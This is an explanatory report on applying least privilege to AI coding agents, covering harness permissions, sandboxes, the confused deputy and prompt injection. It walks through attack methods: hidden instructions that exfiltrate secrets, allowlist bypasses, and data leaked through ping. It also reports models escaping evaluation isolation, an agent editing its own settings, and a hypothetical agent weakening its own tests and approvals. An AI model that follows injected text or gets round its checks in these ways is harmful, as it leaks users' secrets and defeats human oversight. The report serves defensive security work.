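# Exposing an AI system's commands to untrusted or self-modifying code: the risks and the principle of least privilege

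## What a command surface is and what least privilege requires

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool here is a command that, for example, reads a file, runs a program, queries a database or sends a message. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do most of their work this way. Commands make an agent useful, but they also make its mistakes more harmful, since a model that can only write text cannot delete a database.

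The risk grows when something unvetted can use those commands, such as a downloaded package, a web page with hidden instructions, or a script that the agent wrote an hour ago and has since rewritten. Computer security has long addressed this kind of problem with the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its current job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for machines shared by many people. It is easy to state but harder to apply to an agent, partly because an agent's job can change with every sentence its user types, and partly because the agent can treat ordinary text as instructions.

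### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a test is failing. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the model the question and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required argument format. The model cannot run any of these tools itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* states: "The model never runs anything on its own." Instead, it sends back a structured request that names a tool (say, the one that runs shell commands) and gives its arguments (say, the command that starts the test suite).

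The harness then checks the request against its rules. In Claude Code, it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the call through. A broad deny rule therefore always overrides a narrower allow rule. Because the harness enforces these rules outside the model, a line in the prompt telling the agent never to touch the production database influences what the model tries but not what the harness lets through. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* why this separation is useful. If a probabilistic check correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can search for the other 1% and exploit it.

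If the call passes, a program starts. It can access whatever the account it runs under can access, and that account usually belongs to whoever launched the harness. A few tools run on somebody else's machine; Anthropic runs web searches and one kind of code execution on its own servers. When the program finishes, the harness adds its output to the conversation as a tool result and sends the conversation back to the model, which either requests another call or stops.

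The model receives only a tool's description and result, not the tool's code. The result arrives as text in the same conversation as the developer's question.

### The command surface

The command surface of an AI system is the set of all commands that can be called through it, with the data and systems each can reach. What the commands can reach matters more than how many there are. If one of only three tools runs shell commands, the surface includes every program on the machine and every file the account can open. IT staff at the University of Vermont describe two ways Claude Code can access a user's files. Its built-in tools for reading, editing and searching run inside the Claude Code process, while shell commands start separate programs. Both can reach the same files, but a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Similarly, an administrator can restrict the agent's web-fetching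 tool to a few approved sites, but if the shell is still available, an ordinary download program can reach any address.

Some commands can also do more than their names suggest. Claude Code treats certain uses of git, the version-control program, as read-only and runs them without a prompt. But it prompts when a command changes directory before running git, because git can execute programs stored in the new directory. Several developer utilities run whatever command follows their name, so a standing approval for the utility approves every such command. To measure a command surface, one has to trace everything each command can start or change. A list of tools shows little of this when one of the tools is a shell.

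The surface depends on the harness and the account, so the same model can have a small one in one product and a large one in another. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) collect evidence that the harness strongly affects results. On one set of 50 mobile-development tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite preliminary experiments by OpenAI, in which the rate at which its models compromised infrastructure outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with a research set-up. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, and on a single evaluation, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the harness.

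### Untrusted code, and text that acts like code

Untrusted code is code whose author or content nobody has vetted. A familiar example is a downloaded package or repository, whose code runs when someone installs the package or runs the project's tests. A repository can also supply part of an agent harness's configuration. A project opened in Claude Code may bring its own permission rules, tool servers, skills (stored procedures or pieces of code that an agent can load and reuse) and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set moments). Claude Code ignores a repository's allow rules until the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder, but it applies deny and ask rules at once because they can only restrict. A scripted run never shows the dialog, and Anthropic advises users to decide what such a run may execute before starting one in a repository they did not write.

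Third-party tools and skills also pose a risk because they change. Gertler and colleagues describe the "rug-pull" attack, in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted because of that vetting.

Although the user chose the model, code that it writes after reading material an outsider could influence also counts as untrusted, at least until someone has looked at it. For example, the model might read a bug report that anyone on the internet could have filed, and then write a script. Whoever filed the report may have influenced that script, which will run with the same access as any other.

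This last case depends on how language models handle text. An agent may act on a paragraph of English in a project's documentation that a compiler would ignore. The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as text, and it predicts what text should come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the technology "inherently does not distinguish" between instruction and data. Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. SQL injection, the older attack, slips database commands into something like a web form, and programmers learned to stop it by passing the command and the form's contents to the database separately. Nobody has an equivalent defence for models. The NCSC lists the attempts (detecting injections, training models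 to put real instructions first, marking which text is data) and regards them all as adding a distinction on top of a system that lacks one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's conclusion that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

Christodorescu and colleagues show why training a model to ignore every instruction that does not come from the user would be too strict. A tool's documentation has to change what the agent does, or the agent could not use the tool. An agent asked to summarize a bug report may find that the bug depends on another one, and it should read that report too. They compare this to dynamic code loading, where a program fetches and runs new code while it is already running. Web browsers routinely do this with scripts written by strangers. But a browser generally has a record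 of which address a script came from, limits which page data the script can read, and can check that the script hasn't changed since the site's developer approved it. An agent has no reliable record of where an instruction came from, and no firm boundary inside the model around what the instruction may affect. It is quite feasible, however, to put a boundary around the programs that the harness starts.

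### Code that changes itself

Self-modifying code can change its own program, tools, settings or standing instructions, and so its later behaviour. An agent with write access to the files that store these can modify itself, even if nobody designed it to.

Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code includes a warning about changed settings. If a sandboxed session can write to the files from which Claude Code loads its configuration, it can leave behind hooks, permission rules or tool servers that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. A changed tool might be a log-tidying script that an agent saved as a skill and later edited so that it also deletes the original logs. Every later task that loads the skill gets the new behaviour. An example of a changed program is the harness, the software that checks an agent's calls. Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents now generate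 portions of their own harness code.

Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, then switches off the approval that governed the tool. No single step need look like a loss of control, but by the end the agent has weaker checks on its work and more power to act. Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem in 1975. To find out whether a user named O'Hara can open a certain file, they wrote, one has to ask whether he has access now, whether he can change the record of who has access, whether he can change who may change that record, and so on. Similarly, to know what an agent could do later, we need to know who can write to the file that holds its permission rules, as well as what those rules allow now.

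### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for protection systems. They said that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws, but that the principles would at least make flaws fewer and less serious. They meant the principles as warnings more than as absolute rules. Three of the eight matter most for agents.

Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with only the privileges needed for the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also gives investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege, because fewer programs held it.

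This is fairly easy for a phone app, since its developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions in advance. An agent has no developer who can do this. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to add a comment to issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The right grant is easy to write down. The agent may open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but may not access anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. However, nobody could have written this grant before the user typed the request. If the user next wants a summary of the same issue, the grant should change again, but by then the agent's context already holds text that strangers may have written. Wiping the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

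Under refusal by default, a system lists what it permits and refuses everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "fail-safe defaults" and credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to make the system refuse something legitimate, which users soon complain about, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to make it allow something it should refuse, which nobody notices in normal use.

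Claude Code's deny rules for shell commands match the text of a command, so a rule does not match the same program invoked in a different form. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". But when Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it fails safely by prompting the user instead of treating the command as read-only. Codex starts with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and its optional network proxy permits no outside address until the user lists one.

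The third principle, "complete mediation", requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority behind it may have changed. Both are difficult with agents. A "don't ask again" approval reuses an earlier check, as does continuing to trust a tool after its code has changed. Identifying the source of a request is even harder, because the harness can determine that a call came from the model but cannot reliably determine whose text led the model to make it.

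Where an agent's actions are checked also matters. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks is of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests the clicks produce, because those requests show whether the agent is posting a comment or deleting a project.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is the access a program gets from the account it runs under, regardless of its task. A developer's account can typically open the developer's private keys and every project on the disk. If the developer's agent starts a small program to sort a list of names, that program can also open those keys and projects unless something else stops it.

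*The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the systems architect Norm Hardy, is the classic account of what can go wrong. Hardy presents it as a nearly true story from some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, SYSX, and users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used. So that it could write these to a file in SYSX, Hardy's group gave it a licence to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

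A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own access for someone who lacks it. In the example from UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture slides, the system did check whether the compiler could write to the billing file, and it could. But the compiler had authority from both the user and the licence, and it could not tell the operating system which one it was using for a particular write.

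Hardy rules out the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse names in SYSX, because the code predates that name and some people may legitimately write there. It cannot refuse just the billing file by name, because other files are sensitive too and more will be added. The code was correct until the compiler received its licence. An agent can go wrong in the same way when someone connects one more tool to it and nothing else changes.

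Least privilege would have saved the billing records if the compiler had been licensed to write only to the statistics file. But Hardy points out that the statistics file needs protecting too. The compiler must be able to write to it, so a user could still ruin it by naming it as the destination for debugging output. A narrow grant limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't prevent a user from misdirecting the deputy.

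Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules kept growing. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". His remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, the user would give it another for the output file, and each write would use one or the other. File names would no longer be needed, so a user would have no name to abuse. Hardy's group had feared that the tickets would take up too much storage, but their capability-based systems were usually smaller than the equivalents built on access lists.

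The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and Hardy's remedy helps explain why the problem is inherent. In his compiler, one piece of code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right permission. A model composes every call from its whole context, which mixes the user's words with text from strangers, so it has no separate pieces to which a programmer could attach different permissions.

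### Permissions and sandboxes

A permission determines whether the agent may make a given call. A sandbox enforces limits on what a running program can reach: files, network, other processes, and system calls, which request services from the operating system. Both big vendors of coding agents separate the two. In Codex, the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask, and the sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do. OpenAI says that programs started by a command inherit the same boundaries, so a package manager or test runner has no more access than the command that launched it.

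Either control can fail while the other holds. A Claude Code rule that forbids reading a password file covers the built-in file tools and the common shell commands that name the file, but not a script that opens the file itself. If the user has allowed the agent to run scripts, the permission layer will allow the call without applying the rule. More generally, according to UT Austin slides on agent permissions, none of the rules constrain what a shell subprocess does once it is running. A sandbox that hides the file from every process would still prevent the script from reading it.

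A sandbox can also work correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Gertler and colleagues describe a correctly isolated process that carries out an unauthorized destructive operation within its own workspace. For example, an agent could delete a week of uncommitted work in the project folder without leaving the sandbox. Only a rule about deletion, or a person answering an approval prompt, would prevent that.

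The reverse failure occurs when the permission layer works but the sandbox fails. A user reasonably approves a run of the test suite, and a program inside it breaks out of the sandbox. No approval rule can contain the program after that. Gertler and colleagues recount a real escape that OpenAI reported. In July 2026, while the company was testing its models' hacking skills in-house, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and some belonging to other organisations. Those evaluations ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's released products.

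More often, the boundary was probably never where the user thought it was. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, but its file tools, third-party tool servers and hooks run directly on the user's machine, so a deny rule may be the only restriction on a tool server. Turning the sandbox on also relaxes some permissions. By default, shell commands inside it run without a prompt, even if the user has set a general rule to ask before every shell command, because the sandbox is meant to replace the prompt. Narrower ask rules still apply, such as one for publishing code to a shared repository. Users who turn on the sandbox as an extra layer of protection may not realize that they have given up some prompts.

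## How untrusted code and text come to use an agent's commands

An outsider can usually misuse an agent by putting text or code where the agent will come across it. The outsider seldom has to break a sandbox or defeat a permission rule, because the agent uses commands it already has. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An attacker emails a developer a project report with a passage hidden inside an ordinary status update. The passage looks like a system notice and lists two steps to carry out before the analysis. The first step copies the agent's environment variables into a file. These are settings that a program inherits from whatever started it, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. The second step uploads the file to a web address the attacker controls. The developer then asks the agent to summarize the report. Shan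 and colleagues ran attacks of this kind on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and works with many different models. Some of the models carried out the hidden steps.

### From a shared report to a leaked key

An attacker can reach an agent through almost anything it reads. Shan and colleagues list pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), emails, web pages and data files. The attacker never interacts with the agent directly and needs no account on the developer's machine.

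The hidden passage in the report example works only if the model takes it for an instruction. But outside material can also take effect without misleading the model. A project's version-control settings can redefine a familiar command so that it starts somebody else's script. When a Python program imports a standard library module, Python may instead load a file of the same name from the current folder. In both cases, the agent's routine request runs someone else's code. Training the model to spot suspicious text wouldn't help, because the model may never see any.

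Any code or command an agent runs has the agent's access, which is usually the user's. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, point out that coding harnesses deliberately reuse the machine's own shell, search utilities and programs for downloading files. Security engineers say attackers are "living off the land" when they use only programs already on the victim's machine. A coding agent works this way by design, so an attacker only has to redirect it. Hegelich and colleagues argue that most of the resulting failures are old ones, such as a link that leads out of the permitted folder, or a file that someone swaps after it is checked but before it is used. Agents string such steps together faster and require less skill of the attacker, who can write the instructions in English.

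The last step is to combine actions that are each normal for the agent. A coding agent routinely reads configuration files and sends web requests, but it leaks a secret if it reads a file containing one and then sends the contents in a request. A rule that checks each call separately may allow both. The two calls can also come from different agents. If one agent is allowed to read secrets but has no network access, and another has network access but is not allowed to read secrets, a secret can still leak when the first agent copies it to a folder they share and the second sends it out.

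Hegelich and colleagues tested this with twelve attacks of five stages each and twelve legitimate workflows. An idealized policy that checked each action separately against the task stopped eight of the twelve attacks. A cruder rule, which recorded only whether there had been contact with untrusted material, rejected ten of the twelve legitimate workflows. Their own system labels data by how trustworthy and how sensitive it is, and keeps the labels as the data moves between tools and files. It stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate workflows. They built the system and the small test set themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do against other people's attacks. The four attacks that got past the idealized policy are more informative, because they show that an attack can succeed even when every step is correctly checked against the task.

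### Two products that IBM attacked

Most published attacks concern open-source agents, or commercial ones that researchers could examine only from outside. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which companies' own products did no better, although they go through stricter reviews. The IBM Research team regularly carries out penetration tests, attacking systems to find their weaknesses before criminals do. It attacked the two products in 2025 and published the results in May 2026.

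The first product was an assistant for fixing bugs on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss problems with it in "issues". When a developer put a special tag on an issue, the assistant received the issue's text, all its comments and a copy of the repository. One or more agents looked for the faulty code and proposed a fix, and a judging step chose among their answers. If the developer had enabled editing, further agents wrote the changes, which came back as a comment or a pull request for the developer to review.

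Anyone who can open an issue can write text that this assistant will read. They can't tag the issue themselves, but the repository's owner may do so in good faith. The testers found that the assistant did not try to reproduce a reported bug. It compared the error messages in the issue with the code, and when the two disagreed, it often relied on the issue. An attacker could therefore invent an error and tell the assistant to change its own copy of the code to match. The original repository was unchanged, but the assistant then worked from the altered copy, which could influence the fix it recommended.

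The developers had relied on the owner's consent. They told the testers that anyone who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner saw the formatted text that GitHub displays, while the assistant read the raw text. The testers put instructions inside a link that had no visible text, so the owner saw only blank space and consented to an issue that looked harmless.

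A second safeguard restricted the assistant's terminal to a list of permitted commands, which the developers had compiled from those that came up often in benchmark tests. They left out commands they considered dangerous, banned certain options of the permitted ones, and disallowed the symbols that redirect a command's output. This failed because they had judged commands by what people normally use them for, and some of the permitted utilities can also start other programs. They had banned one option of a file-search utility that does this but missed another that does nearly the same thing, and a permitted text-editing utility had a little-known feature with the same effect. The system also skipped the list of forbidden commands whenever a command matched the permitted list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

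This gap let the testers run any program on the machine that hosted the assistant. They opened a connection from there to an outside server and typed commands through it. The assistant ran in a container, which is supposed to isolate a program from its surroundings, but this one could reach internal storage that held copies of subscribers' repositories. A malicious issue in one project could therefore expose code from other projects.

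The third safeguard was the company's existing cloud infrastructure, which had hosted ordinary applications and included logging and monitoring. The monitoring raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. Watching outside connections may be reasonable for an ordinary application, which offers a fixed set of functions, but an agent writes and runs new commands in response to whatever it reads. Eykholt and colleagues call the result a "controllable insider threat".

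The second product let customers design chatbot agents from a library of tools and publish them at a public address. The testers asked whether a customer could get at the underlying platform, leaving aside the obvious possibility that a customer might build a malicious agent on purpose. Two tools made such access easy, a Python interpreter and one that let customers write new tools in Python. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they regarded the product as a playground and assumed that customers would add their own safeguards before putting an agent to serious use. But even good safeguards of that kind would not have protected the platform from the customers themselves.

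When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside server, the model produced a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder had a debugging screen where a customer could run a custom tool with any input without using the model, so the model's training to refuse dangerous requests did not apply.

The testers found security certificates and the addresses of internal services inside the container. Nothing restricted outgoing connections, and programs faced few limits on the system calls they could make. Some files persisted from one container to the next, so one customer might be able to read files left by another.

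Eykholt and colleagues chose the two products themselves and give no success rates, so the tests can't show how common such flaws are. They had the first product's source code, though they say a determined attacker could have learned much the same by probing. The GitHub assistant used open-weight models from 2025. A current model might ignore more of the hidden instructions, but a better model would have made no difference to the debugging screen, the leftover files or the open network.

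### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

Christodorescu and colleagues also analysed eleven attacks on well-known products. In their view, all eleven violated secure information flow, a principle that governs where data may travel and whose data may influence an action. The table lists the other principles they name in discussing each attack. Tamper resistance means that an attacker can't alter the parts of a system that its security depends on. "Human weak link" refers to attackers tricking people, and they can now trick agents too.

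| Target | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message with a hidden prompt led it to gather private data and encode it in a link, which the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (open ports) | A web page led it to start a web server over its own files and open it to the internet | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT's memory feature | A document or website planted a lasting instruction that sent later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
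| Amp | An injected prompt led it to edit its own settings so that unauthorized code ran | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded text file led it to decode a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools built on language models | An injected prompt produced output with control codes that the terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub issue led it to copy personal details from a site where the user was logged in to the attacker's page | None named |
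| Devin (secrets) | A web page led it to send environment variables to the attacker | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A ticket in Jira, a task tracker, led it to leak secrets and cloud credentials | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | A code file led it to send access keys out inside address lookups | Least privilege |
| Agents that operate a computer ("AI ClickFix") | A web page led the agent to paste a command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

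Least privilege appears in six of the eleven cases, complete mediation in four, tamper resistance in three and the human weak link in one. The summary table also lists Operator under the human weak link. The cases were chosen to illustrate a variety of weaknesses, so the counts don't show how often each occurs in practice.

The figure for least privilege may be too low. Operator's task was to investigate a GitHub issue, which did not require access to the settings page of another website where its user was logged in. Christodorescu and colleagues do not count this as a violation of least privilege, but limiting Operator's access to what the task required would also have stopped the attack. The first attack on Devin exploited the clearest violation of least privilege. Devin's developers had supplied a tool for testing web applications, which made a port (a numbered channel for network connections)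 reachable from outside. The tool could open any port, including one that led to the whole file system.

The Claude Code attack shows that a permission system can treat a dangerous command as safe. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it let ping, which tests whether another machine is reachable, run without approval. Ping looks up a machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup can carry stolen data to the attacker's server.

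The Cursor case required the developer to have turned off confirmation prompts for the Jira connection or turned on a mode that minimizes them. Developers use such modes because constant prompts slow them down. Without the prompts, the main obstacle was the model's safety training, and small changes in wording got around it.

The attacks on ChatGPT's memory and on Amp outlasted the conversations in which they began. ChatGPT would load the planted memory in later conversations, when the user might have long forgotten the document that caused it. OpenAI's fix added a check on the addresses that ChatGPT contacts, which makes it harder to send data out. Christodorescu and colleagues would also have the user approve anything that enters the memory. They add that automatic checks on free text or web addresses often rely on classifiers, which also make mistakes.

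### What browsers do with strangers' code

Browsers track where each script came from and limit what it can read. They also have other protections against untrusted code that agents lack. A site's Content Security Policy determines which outside scripts a page may load, and a sandboxed frame isolates third-party content from the page around it.

A browser can also rely on a site owner who decided beforehand which scripts the page should include, but an agent's user typically gives a loose request and expects the agent to work out the rest from what it finds. Android discourages apps from loading new code while they run, but Christodorescu and colleagues regard this flexibility in agents as highly desirable, so developers can't simply remove it.

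Agents can also undermine the protections that browsers already have. In the DeepSeek attack, the malicious script ran inside DeepSeek's own page, so the browser did not treat it as foreign. The text file could not have run there on its own, but the assistant decoded it and turned it into a working script.

### Why a model that usually resists is not a boundary

Developers can train models to resist injected instructions, and the better models refuse many of them. Shan and colleagues ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six different models, keeping the harness and tools the same. The weakest model withstood 17% of the scenarios and the strongest 83%, so even the strongest failed about eight. Adding a layer of allowlists, pattern checks and human approval raised the best score to about 92%, but the lowest rose only to 19%. Newer models may well do better, but it is unclear how much better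 a model would have to be before developers could give it dangerous commands and rely on it to refuse injected instructions.

Suppose that each attempt at an injection succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

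If a model resists 99% of attempts, the chance *p* that any one attempt succeeds is 1%. An attacker who tries ten times has a chance of nearly 10% of succeeding at least once. This chance passes one half after 69 attempts and reaches about 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. If the developer reduces *p* to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts instead of 100 to reach 63%. In general, when *p* is small, about 1/*p* attempts give a 63% chance. Better training proportionally increases the number of attempts an attacker needs, but many of them take little effort, since a single poisoned web page counts as an attempt on every agent that reads it.

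Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the danger from an attacker who repeats one wording and understate the danger from an attacker who tries many. Suppose one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks a wording at random and keeps repeating it has a 1% chance of success, however many times they try. An attacker who tries all hundred is certain to succeed.

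Attackers have good reason to revise an injection that fails, especially if the system gives them feedback. IBM's testers found that the GitHub assistant posted detailed feedback even when an injection failed. The assistant was open to the public, so an attacker could practise on their own repository, improve the text after each failure, and approach a valuable target only once it worked. Christodorescu and colleagues add that attackers can automate the search. A model's internal representation of text is continuous, which lets optimization methods find inputs that look harmless but still cause a violation.

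A model's resistance is still useful because it reduces accidents and gives a monitoring system more failed attempts to detect, but nobody can yet prove that a language model will refuse every forbidden request. A firm rule against outgoing connections works the same way on every attempt. If the rule contains a mistake, as the IBM tests showed it can, an attack that exploits it will work every time, but an engineer can find and correct the mistake.

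### The Binance theft and the Pentagon agent

Two incidents that came to light in late October 2026 show how an AI tool's access may worsen a security failure, though the public evidence on both is incomplete. On October 29, attackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, provisionally traced the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop, from which an attacker got into a service container and submitted unauthorized withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that its wallets' private keys had leaked.

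A few days later, Binance said that the attackers had used a fake job interview and an internal AI tool, as Betz (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*. The interview included a coding exercise, which the engineer downloaded. According to Hegelich and colleagues, the attackers tampered with a program that manages Python versions on the engineer's machine, then used the AI tool to compromise two more engineers, who worked on wallets. The attackers obtained a token for deploying containers and used it to reach the service that authorizes wallet transactions. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview*, the engineers' computers had been compromised for months, and the withdrawals went on for nearly four hours.

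The attackers apparently did not need to steal a key, because they could reach a service that was entitled to authorize transactions. The AI tool seems to have helped them in a similar way, because it could reach more than the laptop they started from. Hegelich and colleagues quote a commentator who called such a tool "a remote-administration system with a chat window". But Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) rightly cautions that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft, and that the investigation continues. It is also unclear how much difference the tool made, since attackers with months of access to developers' machines might have found another route.

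The other incident is disputed. WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that a contractor employed by the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a secure Pentagon system. Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, relays WIRED's report that the agent ran there for two months and appears to have sent logins to a risky website. The system was on a network for unclassified information, whose connection to the internet is heavily protected. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) adds that, in WIRED's account, the contractor gave the agent their own login so it could write code and start cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls.

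The agent also appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), reports that the transfer happened while the agent was connecting to outside tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already marked the website as high-risk because a flaw in it could let attackers inject instructions into coding agents and steal credentials. WIRED's source did not know whether the site had kept the data. Accenture says that an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Hegelich and colleagues present the leak as established, but WIRED reports only that it appears to have happened.

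WIRED gives no evidence that an attacker got into classified systems, and it does not report that anyone injected instructions into the agent. If its sources are right, the agent may have sent the credentials out during its ordinary work, because it had an administrator's login and internet access.

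## Granting only the tools, targets and data a task needs

Many of the agents in these attacks had access that their tasks did not require. Devin did not need a tool that opened its whole file system to the internet to test a web application, and IBM's GitHub assistant did not need access to copies of other customers' code to fix a bug in one project. Microsoft (2026) warns that organisations are giving agents tools and delegated authority faster than they are adapting the systems meant to constrain those agents. Narrower access limits what an outsider's text can accomplish if the model follows it, although the text can still reach the model.

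### Five places to narrow access

Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on a GitHub issue. A developer can restrict which tools the agent has, when it may call them, what it may use them on, how much data they return, and what it can pass to other agents.

The bluntest way to restrict an agent is to leave tools off the list that the harness sends to the model. If the harness also refuses calls to unlisted tools, an injected instruction cannot cause one to run. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) tested a tighter allowlist in a scenario where agents had used a more powerful tool than they needed in 40% of runs. With the tighter list they never did, but task success fell by 10%.

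Some tasks need a dangerous tool only briefly. An agent that answers an email needs to send a reply eventually, but not while it is still reading strangers' messages. The harness can withhold the sending tool until the agent is ready to reply.

A tool that a task requires can still do harm if an agent uses it on the wrong target. Many online services control access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize an app without giving it a password. Each OAuth "scope" permits a group of operations, such as sending email. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an ordinary scope does not specify the recipient or the task. Software for building agents often has the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent gets but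 by default do not authorize each call.

A tool that reads email might return the one message the user mentioned, the last twenty, or the whole mailbox. Returning less gives the agent fewer secrets to leak and less text from strangers to read. Per-call limits don't prevent an agent from accumulating data over many permitted calls, a problem that Surapani and colleagues count among the main unsolved gaps.

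An agent can start sub-agents to handle parts of its job. A sub-agent that summarizes documents doesn't need its parent's permission to write files, but it will have that permission if it runs with the same credentials.

### Measuring excess access

Let *G* be the set of tool–target pairs that an agent has, and *N* the set that its task needs. The excess access is

*G* \ *N*

which means every pair in *G* that is not in *N*. The reverse difference, *N* \ *G*, contains what the task needs but the agent lacks. Least privilege requires the first set to be empty, and the agent can finish the task only if the second is empty too.

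*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how large the excess can be with the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to tools. If the user logs in with a common type of access token, the assistant receives about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in any repository open to that user. If the user has 30 repositories and every tool works on each of them, *G* contains 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs, of which up to 16 × 30 = 480 can write. Commenting on one issue needs only one write pair, so up to 479 are excess.

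Limiting the token to the right repository would leave 16 write pairs. Limiting the agent to the commenting tool, but in all repositories, would leave 30. Both limits together would reduce the excess to zero, but the agent could still comment on the wrong issue, because a whole repository counts as one target here.

The count also gives a harmless comment and an overwritten file equal weight, and it leaves out what pairs of permissions allow together. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The danger came from the agent having private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out at the same time. Some designs therefore forbid certain combinations of permissions as well as individual ones.

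Excess access is common in ordinary computing. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, of which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations when its tools needed 32. The extra permissions would have allowed it to change and delete emails, although ChatGPT presented the connector as read-only. Claude's Notion connector requested permission for 32 operations and needed 29. The vendors may have reduced these permissions since.

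### Rules written by hand

The most direct way to shrink *G* is for a person to write down what the agent may do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a language for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, under conditions on the arguments. One rule might allow the agent to read emails only if it asks for the 20 most recent, and another might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Progent checks each call against the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks it if none match. It returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

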